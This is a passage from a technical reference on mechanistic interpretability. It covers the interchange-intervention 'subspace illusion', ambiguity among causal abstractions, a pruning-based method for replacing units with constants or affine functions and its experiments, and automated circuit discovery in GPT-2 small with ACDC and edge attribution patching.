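Linear maps have a problem of their own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate with a network that simply returns its input x:

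- H1 = x
- H2 = 0
- H3 = x
- output = 2·H2 + H3

H1 has no connection to the output. H2 is dormant, meaning it is always zero on ordinary inputs but would change the output if set to another value. H3 carries x to the output.

Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source, and a successful swap of x should change the output from 1 to 5.

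| What is swapped | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between H1 and H2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the position along the direction depends on H1 + H2, which is 1 on the base and 5 on the source. The swap raises this sum by 4 by adding 2 to each unit. The change in H1 has no effect, but the change in H2 adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. H1 provides the information about x, and H2 provides the influence on the output. This works for every base and source, so the direction has an IIA of 100%, although x reaches the output only through H3 on an ordinary run. Swapping H1 and H2 completely, instead of along the halfway direction, gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

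Real language models can have many such combinations. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small produces 3,072 numbers, which a matrix then compresses to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a name-completion task for GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names, in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute very little to the task. Each swap was between two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap pushed the model towards the wrong name. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100%, the model had no preference left on average.

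Swapping along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the preference, while swapping the whole layer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues then split the learned direction into the part that the next matrix discards and the part that it keeps. If the direction is genuine, swapping only the part that the matrix keeps should work just as well, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

The same search worked much better in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A direction learned there removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% after a similar correction. Another direction in the residual stream removed 111.5% without being fitted to swaps. Makelov and colleagues fixed this map in advance by calculating the direction from the attention heads that earlier work had identified as copying the right name.

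The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of the swaps, so a researcher who used IIA would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and one of them may matter without changing the answer on its own. The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows that a direction can have a misleading effect, but only the small network has both the illusion and a perfect IIA.

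### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating a direction rather than from a basic flaw in the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

The small network shows why this is a serious reply. We can describe its hidden layer with three new coordinates at right angles to one another, one of them along the halfway direction. On an ordinary run, this coordinate equals x/√2 and its weight into the output is √2, so it carries exactly x to the output. Of the other two coordinates, one has no weight into the output and the other is always zero. In this description, the halfway direction plays the role that H3 played before, and H3 combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The network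 computes the same function in both descriptions. Unnatural activations don't distinguish the two swaps either. Every ordinary run has activations of the form (x, 0, x), and neither the (3, 2, 1) from the misleading swap nor the (1, 0, 5) from swapping H3 fits that pattern.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network. But they point out that the same change of description in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also think nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction that appears to carry the message, and they find it implausible that all of these directions actually carry it.

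The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a network's own division into parts is a better basis for explaining it than other choices of coordinates. If it is, a direction that works only by activating a normally inactive part of a layer poorly explains what that layer normally does. If all choices of coordinates are equally good, the swaps alone can't show that H3 is what really carries x.

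### Several explanations for one network

In the small network, a single high-level model fits two different places. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, showed both this kind of ambiguity and its reverse. As Sutter and colleagues summarize the result, one algorithm can align with different subspaces of a network, and several algorithms can align with the same network.

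A hypothesis can get a high match score even when the network doesn't compute its answer that way. Suppose a network copies three digits, x, y and z, into three hidden units and then adds all three at once. One hypothesis says that it adds x and y first, and another says that it adds y and z first. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 9) as the source. Swapping in the source's component along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base's activations to (4, 5, 3). The output is then 12, which matches the first hypothesis because it is the source's x + y plus the base's z. Doing the same along the direction halfway between the last two units changes the base's activations to (1, 6.5, 7.5). The output is then 15, which matches the second hypothesis because it is the base's x plus the source's y + z.

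Both hypotheses pass on every pair of inputs, using only a rotation. They both give the correct result because the order of addition doesn't affect it, but they contradict each other about the steps the network takes, and the network follows neither. A researcher who tested only the first would get an IIA of 100% and have no reason to try the second.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which determines the output. On the available inputs, a high-level model in which the other input determines the output still counts as a valid causal abstraction. The two explanations make different predictions only when the inputs differ, which never happens in the data.

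One commenter suggested attaching conditions to explanations, so that this one would apply only when the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. Another commenter showed that for any finite set of inputs, someone could build a model that fits the explanation on all of them but not on another input. Testing on a fixed set of inputs cannot rule this out without some assumption about what networks are like.

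For some purposes, the condition is enough. A company that uses a network on only one kind of data may need correct predictions only for that data. Researchers who want to know what a network will do in unfamiliar situations need the mechanism, because the two inputs may no longer be equal in those situations.

### Checks for a cheap method

These problems also affect methods that avoid training a map, because most of them still use interchange interventions to confirm their results. A method with few fitted parameters is less able to learn the task itself, but if it chooses the best of several thousand candidates, it can still find one that scores well by chance.

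A random-network control repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of map, the same amount of data and the same number of candidates. If the random network scores nearly as well, the score is weak evidence about what the trained network learned. The Alpaca experiments included a control of this kind, which showed that 50% can be too low a baseline. For a method that only selects units, another useful control is to compare the selected units with random sets of the same size from the trained network.

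Held-out interventions need more than new examples of the same kind, as the experiment with names showed. They should include new names, new wording or new ranges of numbers, and they should separate quantities that always occurred together in the data used for the search. They should also use different sources for the same value. If a unit stands for x + y, taking its state from a run with 4 + 5 should have the same effect as taking it from a run with 3 + 6. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the general form of this requirement the abstract invariance condition.

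Some changes to a network's weights don't affect the function it computes. For example, we can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The unit's activations become ten times larger, but its contribution to the next layer stays the same. A method that ranks units by the variance of their activations would still score this unit 100 times higher. Multiplying the variance by the square of the output's gradient with respect to the unit keeps the score the same, because the gradient becomes ten times smaller.

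The same check gives a reason to prefer H3 in the network of Makelov and colleagues. Multiplying the weight into H1 by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because H1 has no connection to the output. With the same base and source as before, swapping H3 still gives 5, but swapping along the halfway direction now gives 41. A new search could find a different mixture of H1 and H2 that gives 5 again, so the researcher should compare the directions the two searches find as well as their scores. This check also treats the network's own units as special, because it rescales one unit at a time.

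## Replacing units with constants or simple functions

The simplest alignment map uses the network's own units as candidate variables, so it doesn't need to be fitted. Asiaee proposed a method of this kind in February 2026. It keeps some units in one layer of a trained network as the variables of the high-level model, and replaces each of the others with a constant or a simple function of the kept units. Asiaee compares the resulting smaller network with the original by interchange interventions. Nobody has to propose an algorithm first, and unlike a flexible non-linear map, this map can't learn the task. A revision titled *Causal Mechanism Reduction* keeps the method, tests it on larger networks and corrects some of the original claims.

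### Removing the units that vary least

The method builds on structured pruning, in which engineers delete whole units from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. The most similar method is variance-based pruning, which Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) introduced in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*. They run data through a network, record the mean and variance of each hidden unit in its MLP layers, and remove the units with the lowest variance. A unit whose activation is always between 2.9 and 3.1 is almost a constant, so replacing it with its mean of 3 changes little.

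Replacing a unit with its mean produces an average squared error equal to the unit's variance. Berisha and colleagues therefore call variance the optimal criterion, but it is optimal for reproducing the hidden activations, not the output. Later layers may not use a unit that varies a lot, or may depend heavily on one that varies little.

The method works well at moderate levels of pruning. DeiT-Base, an image classifier, gets 81.73% of a standard test set right. With 20% of its MLP units removed and no further training, its accuracy was still 80.87%. With 55% removed, accuracy fell to 57.58%, and ten epochs of fine-tuning raised it to 80.67%. Replacing the removed units with their means raised accuracy from 26.04% to 66.40% when half the units were removed and the model was not fine-tuned.

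### Folding a replacement into the next layer

A constant doesn't need a unit to hold it. Suppose the next layer computes z = Wa + b from the activations a, and let W_j be the weights from unit j into that layer. If unit j always has the value c, it always adds c·W_j, so we can move this amount into the bias and delete the unit:

b′ = b + c·W_j

For example, if a unit feeds two others with weights 2 and −1, and we replace it with the constant 3, the first one's bias rises by 6 and the second's falls by 3.

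Asiaee also allows affine replacements, in which a unit becomes a constant plus a weighted sum of retained units. Suppose the next layer computes 2a₁ + 4a₂, and we replace a₂ with 1 + 0.5a₁. The layer then computes 2a₁ + 4(1 + 0.5a₁) = 4a₁ + 4, so the weight on a₁ rises from 2 to 4 and the bias rises by 4. In general, if a_j becomes β plus the sum of w_k·a_k, then each retained weight W_k increases by w_k·W_j and the bias increases by β·W_j.

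Both kinds of folding are exact, meaning that the smaller network gives the same output as the original network with the replacements in place. Any error therefore comes from the replacements. Replacing a unit with a constant is a hard intervention, and replacing it with an affine function is a soft one. The alignment map keeps the retained units and the output and discards the layer's other units. Setting a retained unit to 5 in the original network corresponds to setting the same unit to 5 in the smaller network, but an intervention on a removed unit has no counterpart.

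The revision sketches how to do the same with attention heads. A bias can absorb a head's replacement only if the constant is the same at every token position. Asiaee calls this extension optional, and the main experiments do not rely on it.

### Estimating the cost of one replacement

To choose which units to replace, and with what, we could try every option and measure the loss each time. Asiaee instead estimates the loss from measurements on a calibration set of n examples. For one unit, let A_s be its activation on example s. Let g_s be the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the activation changes, and let h_s be the curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. Replacing the activation with c moves it by c − A_s. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

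change in loss on example s ≈ g_s(c − A_s) + ½h_s(c − A_s)²

Averaging over the calibration set gives an estimate Q(c) of the total cost:

Q(c) = (1/n) Σ [ g_s(c − A_s) + ½h_s(c − A_s)² ]

The best constant is where the slope of Q is zero, so Σg_s + Σh_s(c − A_s) = 0. Solving for c gives

c* = (Σh_s·A_s − Σg_s) / Σh_s

as long as the curvatures have a positive sum. The unit's score is Q(c*), the estimated cost of replacing it with its best constant. The method removes the units with the lowest scores.

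Suppose a unit has activations of 0 and 4 on two examples, with curvatures of 1 and 3 and zero gradients. The best constant is (1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 3. These are the costs of using it and of using the plain mean, which is 2:

| Constant | Cost on the first example | Cost on the second example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 | ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 | ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 | 4 |

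The best constant is closer to 4 because an error on the second example raises the loss three times as much as an equal error on the first. Gradients also shift the best constant. If both gradients were 0.4, a higher activation would increase the loss on both examples, and the best constant would fall to (12 − 0.8) / 4 = 2.8.

Variance-based pruning is a special case of this method. If every gradient is zero and every curvature has the same value α, the best constant is the mean and the score is α/2 times the variance. Asiaee's first version required only that the gradients average to zero, which isn't enough. Suppose the activations are again 0 and 4, both curvatures are 1, and the gradients are 1 and −1. The best constant is still the mean, but the score is 4 instead of the 2 that the variance alone would give. With these gradients, the loss would fall if the low activation were lower and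 the high one higher, but replacing both with the mean moves them the opposite way. The revision corrects this by requiring a zero gradient on every example.

The estimate is less reliable for large changes because its error can grow with the cube of how far the activations move. The revision's bound on the error also grows quickly with the number of layers above the unit, and it doesn't cover changes that switch a later ReLU unit on or off. The formula is therefore most reliable near the output and for units that vary little.

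Because c* minimises only the estimate, a different constant may give a lower actual loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant that gives the lowest actual loss. No formula gives it, so they start from the mean and use gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing its output with their constant caused 33% as much loss as replacing it with the mean. Li and Janson argue that a poorly chosen constant gives later layers misleading input as well as removing information. Their result concerns whole components rather than single units, but it suggests that the choice of constant can matter a great deal. Finding their constant is a form of auxiliary training, which Asiaee's formula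 avoids.

### A score based on the logits

Asiaee's experiments use the layer just before the output, where the next step is a linear map to the logits. The logits are the numbers, one for each class, that the network turns into probabilities. In this layer, the curvature of the usual classification loss is the variance of a unit's outgoing weights, with each class weighted by its predicted probability.

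With two classes, the curvature is about 25 times as large when the network is undecided as when it is 99% sure. A well-trained network is sure about nearly every training example, so the few it is unsure about can largely determine both the constant and the score. This is probably one reason the curvature score, which Asiaee derived from the task loss, did worse than plain variance in the main experiments.

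The score that did best ignores the task loss and asks only how far a replacement moves the logits. Replacing a_j with c changes the logits by W_j(c − a_j), where W_j again holds the unit's outgoing weights. The squared length of this change is ‖W_j‖²(c − a_j)². Its average is smallest when c is the mean, which leaves

logit score = variance of a_j × ‖W_j‖²

The formula needs no labels, and at this layer it is exact for a single unit.

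The first adding network from the start of this reference shows how the two scores differ. A digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25, and the sum of two such digits has a variance of 16.5.

| Unit | Variance | Squared outgoing weight | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 = x + y | 16.5 | 1 | 16.5 |
| H2 = z | 8.25 | 1 | 8.25 |
| H3 = x + y | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |

Variance-based pruning removes H2 first. The network then outputs x + y + 4.5, which is never right. Pruning by logit score removes H3, which has no effect on the output.

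Rescaling a ReLU unit changes neither the network's function nor the unit's logit score. Rescaling by a factor of r multiplies the unit's variance by r² and divides the squared length of its outgoing weights by r², so their product stays the same. If we rescale H2 by 10, its variance rises from 8.25 to 825 and variance-based pruning removes H1 or H3 instead, but the logit score of H2 is still 8.25. According to the revision, the right choice of factors can produce any ranking by variance, provided that no unit is constant.

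The logit score is the variance a unit would have if we first rescaled it so that its outgoing weights had length one. In this layer, its improvement over variance-based pruning therefore comes from putting all units on a standard scale before comparing them. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a score for individual weights that, like the logit score, isn't affected by rescaling, unlike weight magnitude, which is commonly used to decide which weights to remove.

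### A guarantee based on margins

The logit score measures changes in the logits, while IIA depends only on which class has the highest logit. The revision connects them through the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If the original network's logits after a swap are 7 and 3, the margin is 4. As long as each of the smaller network's logits differs from the original's by less than 2, the same class has the highest logit in both networks.

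Let M(t) be the share of swaps after which the original network's margin is t or less. Let D₂ be the average squared length of the difference between the two networks' logits under the same swap. Then for any positive ε,

IIA ≥ 1 − M(2ε) − D₂/ε²

The two networks can disagree only if the margin is 2ε or less or if some logit differs by more than ε. M(2ε) is the share of swaps with a margin of 2ε or less. The last term limits the share with a logit difference above ε, because if more than D₂/ε² of the swaps had a squared difference above ε², the average squared difference would exceed D₂.

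For example, suppose 5% of swaps leave a margin of 4 or less and D₂ is 0.1. With ε = 2, IIA is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1/4 = 92.5%. If every margin is at least γ, the bound simplifies to 1 − 4D₂/γ².

In the last layer, D₂ is easy to measure for constant replacements. The retained units have the same values in both networks after a swap, so they add the same amount to both sets of logits. The difference comes only from the removed units, which the swap doesn't change, so ordinary runs are enough to measure it. The margins are harder to measure because they require running the swaps on the original network. A swap that mixes two inputs may also give two classes nearly equal logits, which makes M large and the bound weak. Asiaee's tables don't include D₂ or the resulting bound for any trained network, so it isn't clear whether the bound is ever close to the IIA measured in the experiments.

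### What the swaps measure on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Asiaee scored the units of the second hidden layer on 2,000 training images, removed some of them and ran 2,000 swaps. In each swap, every retained unit had a 50% chance of taking its value from a second image. IIA here is the share of swaps after which the original and the smaller network predict the same digit. KL divergence measures how far the smaller network's probabilities are from the original's, and zero means they are identical.

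| Units kept | Score | Accuracy | IIA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 of 512 | Logit | 98.1% | 95.2% | 0.035 |
| 384 of 512 | Variance | 98.1% | 95.1% | 0.038 |
| 384 of 512 | Curvature | 98.1% | 93.0% | 0.084 |
| 256 of 512 | Logit | 98.0% | 78.2% | 0.578 |
| 256 of 512 | Variance | 97.9% | 77.6% | 0.609 |
| 256 of 512 | Curvature | 98.0% | 73.2% | 0.861 |

These are averages over ten training runs. Keeping half the units hardly changes accuracy, but the two networks disagree on more than a fifth of the swaps, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

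The way the swaps work helps explain the drop. Suppose the base image is a 3, the source image is an 8, and every unit provides equally strong evidence for the digit in its own image. After the swap, about 128 of the 256 retained units favor 3 and about 128 favor 8. In the original network, the other 256 units still take their values from the base image, so the total evidence strongly favors 3. In the smaller network, those units are constants that favor neither digit, so the network is about equally likely to output 3 or 8.

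Under these crude assumptions, the networks always agree when the two images show the same digit, which happens about 10% of the time, and agree half the time otherwise. IIA would therefore be 55%. Removing units at random gives 55.4%, so 55% is a more useful baseline for this test than zero.

The logit score's advantage over variance is very small. The difference in IIA is 0.07 percentage points with 384 units and 0.56 points with 256 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 1.23), and neither is statistically significant. The improvement in KL divergence with 256 units is significant but only 0.031. The introduction to the first version nevertheless claims higher IIA than variance-based methods, particularly under strong interventions. The revision more accurately says that the method has no large advantage in IIA on ordinary networks.

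A second test uses a small network trained on a logical formula that is true if exactly one of "A and B" and "C or D" is true. With 32 of 64 units kept, the logit score reached 92.7% and variance 92.3%, compared with 79.4% for random removal. With 16 units kept, variance gave slightly higher IIA (82.7% versus 81.4%), but the network selected using the logit score was more accurate.

### The same network after rescaling

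The gap between the scores becomes large when Asiaee rescales the MNIST network. Each unit in the second hidden layer gets its own random factor, from 0.1 to 10 in one test and from 0.01 to 100 in another. Asiaee then repeated the whole procedure with half of the units kept:

| Score | IIA before rescaling | IIA, factors 0.1 to 10 | IIA, factors 0.01 to 100 | KL, factors 0.1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
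| Logit | 78.2% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 0.582 |
| Variance | 77.6% | 61.7% | 59.2% | 1.502 |
| Curvature | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0.833 |
| Random | not reported | 55.4% | 55.4% | 1.852 |

The logit and curvature scores selected the same units as before rescaling. With the wider range of factors, only about 147 of the 256 units selected by variance were also in its original selection. Two random halves of the layer would share 128 on average. Rescaling had therefore removed most of the information in the variance ranking, and the IIA for variance was close to that of random removal.

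This shows that variance alone is a poor basis for claims about causal structure, since two networks with identical behaviour can get different explanations. It doesn't show that variance-based pruning often fails in practice. Asiaee argues that different training runs and optimisers can produce networks that differ by such rescalings, but weight decay, a common training technique, works against extreme ones. It penalises large weights, and for a given function the penalty is smallest when each ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) and *PathProx* (2022) both describe this balance, which holds exactly once training has fully minimised the penalised loss. Training with weight decay is therefore unlikely to leave two otherwise similar units with scales that differ by a factor of 100.

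The symmetry is also exact only for functions such as ReLU, where doubling any input doubles the output. Berisha and colleagues discuss networks that use GELU, a smoother function that maps negative inputs to a narrow range just below zero. Multiplying the input to a GELU unit by 10 doesn't multiply its output by 10, so the same rescaling would change what the network computes.

### Units that depend on one another

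The score measures the error from removing one unit, but the method removes hundreds at once. It treats the total error as the sum of the separate errors, which can be badly wrong. Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 to the same logit. Each has a logit score of 1, so the predicted error from removing both is 2. The true error is 4 if their activations always move together, and 0 if they always move in opposite directions, because they then cancel out.

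The first version assumes that such interactions are small, which would be true if the units' outgoing weights were roughly at right angles to one another, and leaves a systematic check for later. The revision provides one, using a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Asiaee took random blocks of 32 units from the last hidden layer and put their curvatures in a 32-by-32 table, with single units on the diagonal and pairs elsewhere. The ratio of the off-diagonal part's size to the whole table's size would be zero if the units didn't interact. It averaged 0.849, so the pairs account for about 72% of the sum of the squared entries.

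This result was predictable from the shape of the network. Each unit has one outgoing weight for each of the ten classes, so at most ten units can have weight vectors that are all at right angles to each other. If 32 such units have equal curvature, the ratio must be at least 0.83, whatever the weights are. The assumption therefore can't hold for large sets of units in the last hidden layer of a ten-class network.

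The scores can still be useful when their sum is wrong, because the method only needs a good ranking. But interactions affect the ranking too. Asiaee compared removing 128 of the CIFAR-10 network's 256 units at once with removing 64, recalculating the curvature scores, and then removing another 64. Recalculating raised IIA from 58.4% to 61.4% and reduced KL divergence from 0.710 to 0.597. This improvement is larger than the logit score's improvement over variance on MNIST, and it requires only one more round of scoring. The smaller network still disagreed with the original on more than a third of the swaps.

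The revision reports the same pattern for the logit score on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, with a small advantage over variance. A more practical benefit is that the logit score seems less sensitive to unrepresentative calibration data. When Asiaee calibrated on five of the ten classes and tested on all ten, the KL divergence with 500 examples was 0.472 for the logit score and 0.616 for variance. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.480 for the logit score and 0.599 for variance.

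### Why affine replacements can fail the swaps

Affine replacements should lose less information than constants because they use the retained units to predict the removed ones. Asiaee fits them by least squares, giving more weight to examples with high curvature. Each removed unit gets a few "parents", chosen from the retained units whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

On MNIST with 64 of 512 units kept, replacing each removed unit with a simple function of 16 parents, rather than a constant, raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and IIA by 5.1 points. But KL divergence rose by 1.18, so the smaller network's probabilities were much less like the original's. With 128 units kept, the gain in IIA shrank to 1.4 points, and KL divergence was still 0.61 higher than with constants.

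The swaps themselves may explain part of the problem. Suppose that two units both hold x and the network outputs their sum, 2x. Replacing the second unit with a copy of the first leaves the output unchanged on every ordinary input. But suppose the base input has x = 1, the source input has x = 5, and a swap gives the first unit its source value. In the original network, the second unit keeps its base value, so the output is 5 + 1 = 6. In the smaller network, the copy also becomes 5, so the output is 5 + 5 = 10. Replacing the second unit with a constant of 3 would have given 5 + 3 = 8, which is closer to 6 even though the constant is worse on ordinary inputs.

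In the original network, the second unit gets its value from the layer below, and changing the first unit has no effect on it. The affine replacement turns a correlation between the two into a causal link. A function can therefore predict a unit's activation well without being a good causal model of that unit.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the affine variant reached an IIA of about 26% with half of the units kept, less than half of what constants achieved with the curvature score. Parents chosen at random did just as well as parents chosen by correlation.

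### What fine-tuning hides

The revision's largest test uses ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The affine variant's accuracy fell to between 2.6% and 4.4% before fine-tuning, compared with 1% for guessing. Fine-tuning restored the accuracy, but networks pruned at random then did about as well as those pruned by a score. With a quarter of the units kept, random pruning did best.

This result is familiar in pruning. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared fine-tuned pruned networks with networks of the same shape trained from random weights. For all the leading structured pruning methods they examined, fine-tuning gave similar or worse results than training from random weights. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) found that newer criteria did no better than simple ones based on weight size when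 compared under the same conditions, and that the amount of fine-tuning strongly affected the results. Experiments by Berisha and colleagues show that fine-tuning can hide large differences between criteria. After half of the MLP units were removed from DeiT-Base, accuracy was 0.37% with a criterion based on weight size and 66.40% with one based on variance. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the accuracies were 78.88% and 80.99%.

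An engineer who only needs a small, accurate network may not care which units survive, but anyone looking for an abstraction of the original network has to judge the result before fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The high accuracy after fine-tuning shows that the remaining units can relearn the task, not that the original network relied on them. On ImageNet-100, the affine variant had lost nearly all of the original's behaviour before any further training, so it wasn't a faithful abstraction.

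### Where the time goes

According to the main text of the first version, scoring is a single forward pass and checking the result by swaps takes most of the time. Its own timings show the opposite. These are the averages on an ordinary processor for the MNIST network:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Scoring all 512 units on 2,000 images | 0.184 seconds |
| Folding constants into the next layer | less than 0.0001 seconds |
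| Fitting and folding affine functions | 0.20 to 0.32 seconds |
| 2,000 swaps | 0.004 to 0.008 seconds |

Scoring took at least 23 times as long as the swaps. The revision reports the same timings but correctly describes scoring and affine fitting as the steps that take the most time. The swaps are fast because they happen just before the output, so Asiaee can save the activations once and rerun only the last linear map for each swap.

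These timings weaken the argument for using a score as a filter, at least in this experiment. We could instead start with all 512 units, test the removal of each one by swaps, remove the one that does least harm, and repeat until 256 are left. That takes about 98,000 tests. At 0.008 seconds each, the whole search would take roughly 13 minutes, and it would measure interactions between units instead of assuming them away. (A search this thorough could also fit the particular swaps it uses, so it would need new ones for the final check.)

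The filter should save much more computation in an earlier layer, where every swap requires running the rest of the network. But scoring is also harder there, because the simple formula for the curvature applies only to the last hidden layer. The revision's estimate of the computation required also assumes that the gradients and curvatures are already available. Asiaee's timings therefore don't show how well the method scales to large networks.

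### Are 256 units an explanation?

On the first adding network, the logit score gives an ideal result. It removes H3 without hurting performance and leaves H1 and H2, which are the variables S and C of the high-level model. On the second adding network, where the output depends only on G2 = x + y + z, it removes the other two units, correctly showing that x + y is not an intermediate step. The method finds the right answer in both cases without anyone proposing it beforehand.

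The MNIST network, by contrast, still has about 536,000 weights and biases after losing half the units in its second hidden layer, down from 670,000. Each of the 256 retained units computes the same function of 512 earlier activations as it did in the original. Nobody has labeled any of these units, and the swaps don't test whether one stands for a loop, a vertical stroke or anything else. The smaller network may count as an approximate causal abstraction in the formal sense, but a person who couldn't understand the original probably couldn't understand this one either.

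The logical formula makes the gap easier to see because we know what a readable answer would look like. A high-level model of the formula needs one variable for "A and B", another for "C or D", and a rule that combines them. The smallest network in that experiment has 16 retained units. Its IIA measures how closely it matches the 64-unit original, but not whether either network computes "A and B". To find out, someone would have to propose a variable for "A and B" and test it by swaps, as in the earlier work on alignments.

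Removing more units would give a shorter but less faithful list of variables. On MNIST, IIA is already down to 78% with 256 units left, which is still far too many for a person to follow. A network that spreads each concept over many units may have no small set of units that describes it faithfully. The method also can't rotate the layer before choosing units, so it would miss a compact description in other coordinates.

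Asiaee makes modest claims about interpretability in the revision. He describes the smaller networks as easier to inspect because researchers can check their behaviour under interventions. He also warns against treating such a network as an explanation of causes in the real world, or as evidence of safety when the test data are too narrow.

The method may be more useful as preparation for another search. A rotation matrix for 256 units has a quarter as many entries as one for 512, so distributed alignment search would have fewer parameters to fit after pruning. But any variable it found would belong to the smaller network, so the researcher would still have to repeat the swaps in the original, where the removed units are active and may carry part of the same variable.

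## Finding circuits in a frozen network, and adding a little training back

While Asiaee's method chooses which units of a single layer to keep, circuit search leaves the weights fixed and chooses which connections to keep across the whole network. It requires the researcher to supply a task and some pairs of inputs, but not a high-level model. It shows which parts of the network matter for the task, but not what they represent.

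### What a circuit claims

In a transformer, every attention head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, which all later components read, so each component is connected to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a small subset of these connections.

To test a circuit, researchers need a clean input and a corrupted one, which has the same form but a different right answer. For example, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They run the network on the clean input, but every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input. Write z_u for the output of component u in the current run, and z′_u for its output on the corrupted input. Let k_uv be 1 if the connection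 from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Then

input to v = Σ_u [ k_uv·z_u + (1 − k_uv)·z′_u ]

The circuit is faithful if the network still prefers "are" about as strongly as it did before.

This procedure defines a smaller causal model whose components follow the same rules as the network's, except that each omitted connection contributes a fixed reference value. If the smaller model's outputs match the network's, it is a causal abstraction of the network in a limited sense, because the match covers only the output and one kind of intervention.

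In the first adding network, with (1, 2, 3) as the clean input and (4, 5, 6) as the corrupted one, a circuit can keep only the connections from x and y to H1, from z to H2, and from H1 and H2 to the output. This circuit outputs 6, as the full network does. It shows that x and y are combined in H1 before z is included, but not that H1 holds their sum. A high-level model with the variable S = x + y goes further, because it predicts the output after any swap of S. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explaining the components as a separate step after the search. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of such explanations the major downside of automated methods.

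The reference values also affect which connections seem to matter. If the corrupted input is (4, 5, 3) instead, z is the same in both runs, so the comparison can't show that the output depends on z, and the circuit no longer needs any connection from it. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. In the example about keys, a verb is likely to follow either input, so the circuit explains only the choice between "is" and "are".

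### Testing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming connections one at a time. It removes a connection by replacing its value with the corrupted one, runs the network, and measures how much the KL divergence between the original output probabilities and the new ones increases. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the connection stays out. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

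On one task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and has to continue it with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

Because ACDC tests each connection after making the earlier cuts, it can handle some cases of redundancy. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if either of two connections carries a 1, and both do. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a method that scores them separately would discard both. ACDC removes the first, finds that the second now matters, and keeps it. But which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests, and the finished circuit doesn't show that the network had a backup.

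ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. In the name-completion task, some attention heads push the model away from the correct name. ACDC found these heads only with very small thresholds, and not at all when it measured the model's preference between the two names instead of KL divergence.

The main obstacle is the number of runs, since each connection needs its own. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took 5.2 hours on one H100 to search GPT-2 small with 200 examples of the name task. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has about 119 times as many connections and 110 times as many parameters. If the time grew in proportion to both, the same search would take roughly eight years on one H100.

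### Scoring every connection at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the separate runs with an estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), asks how fast the loss L changes as the input to a component changes, and multiplies that slope by the size of the change that corruption would cause:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

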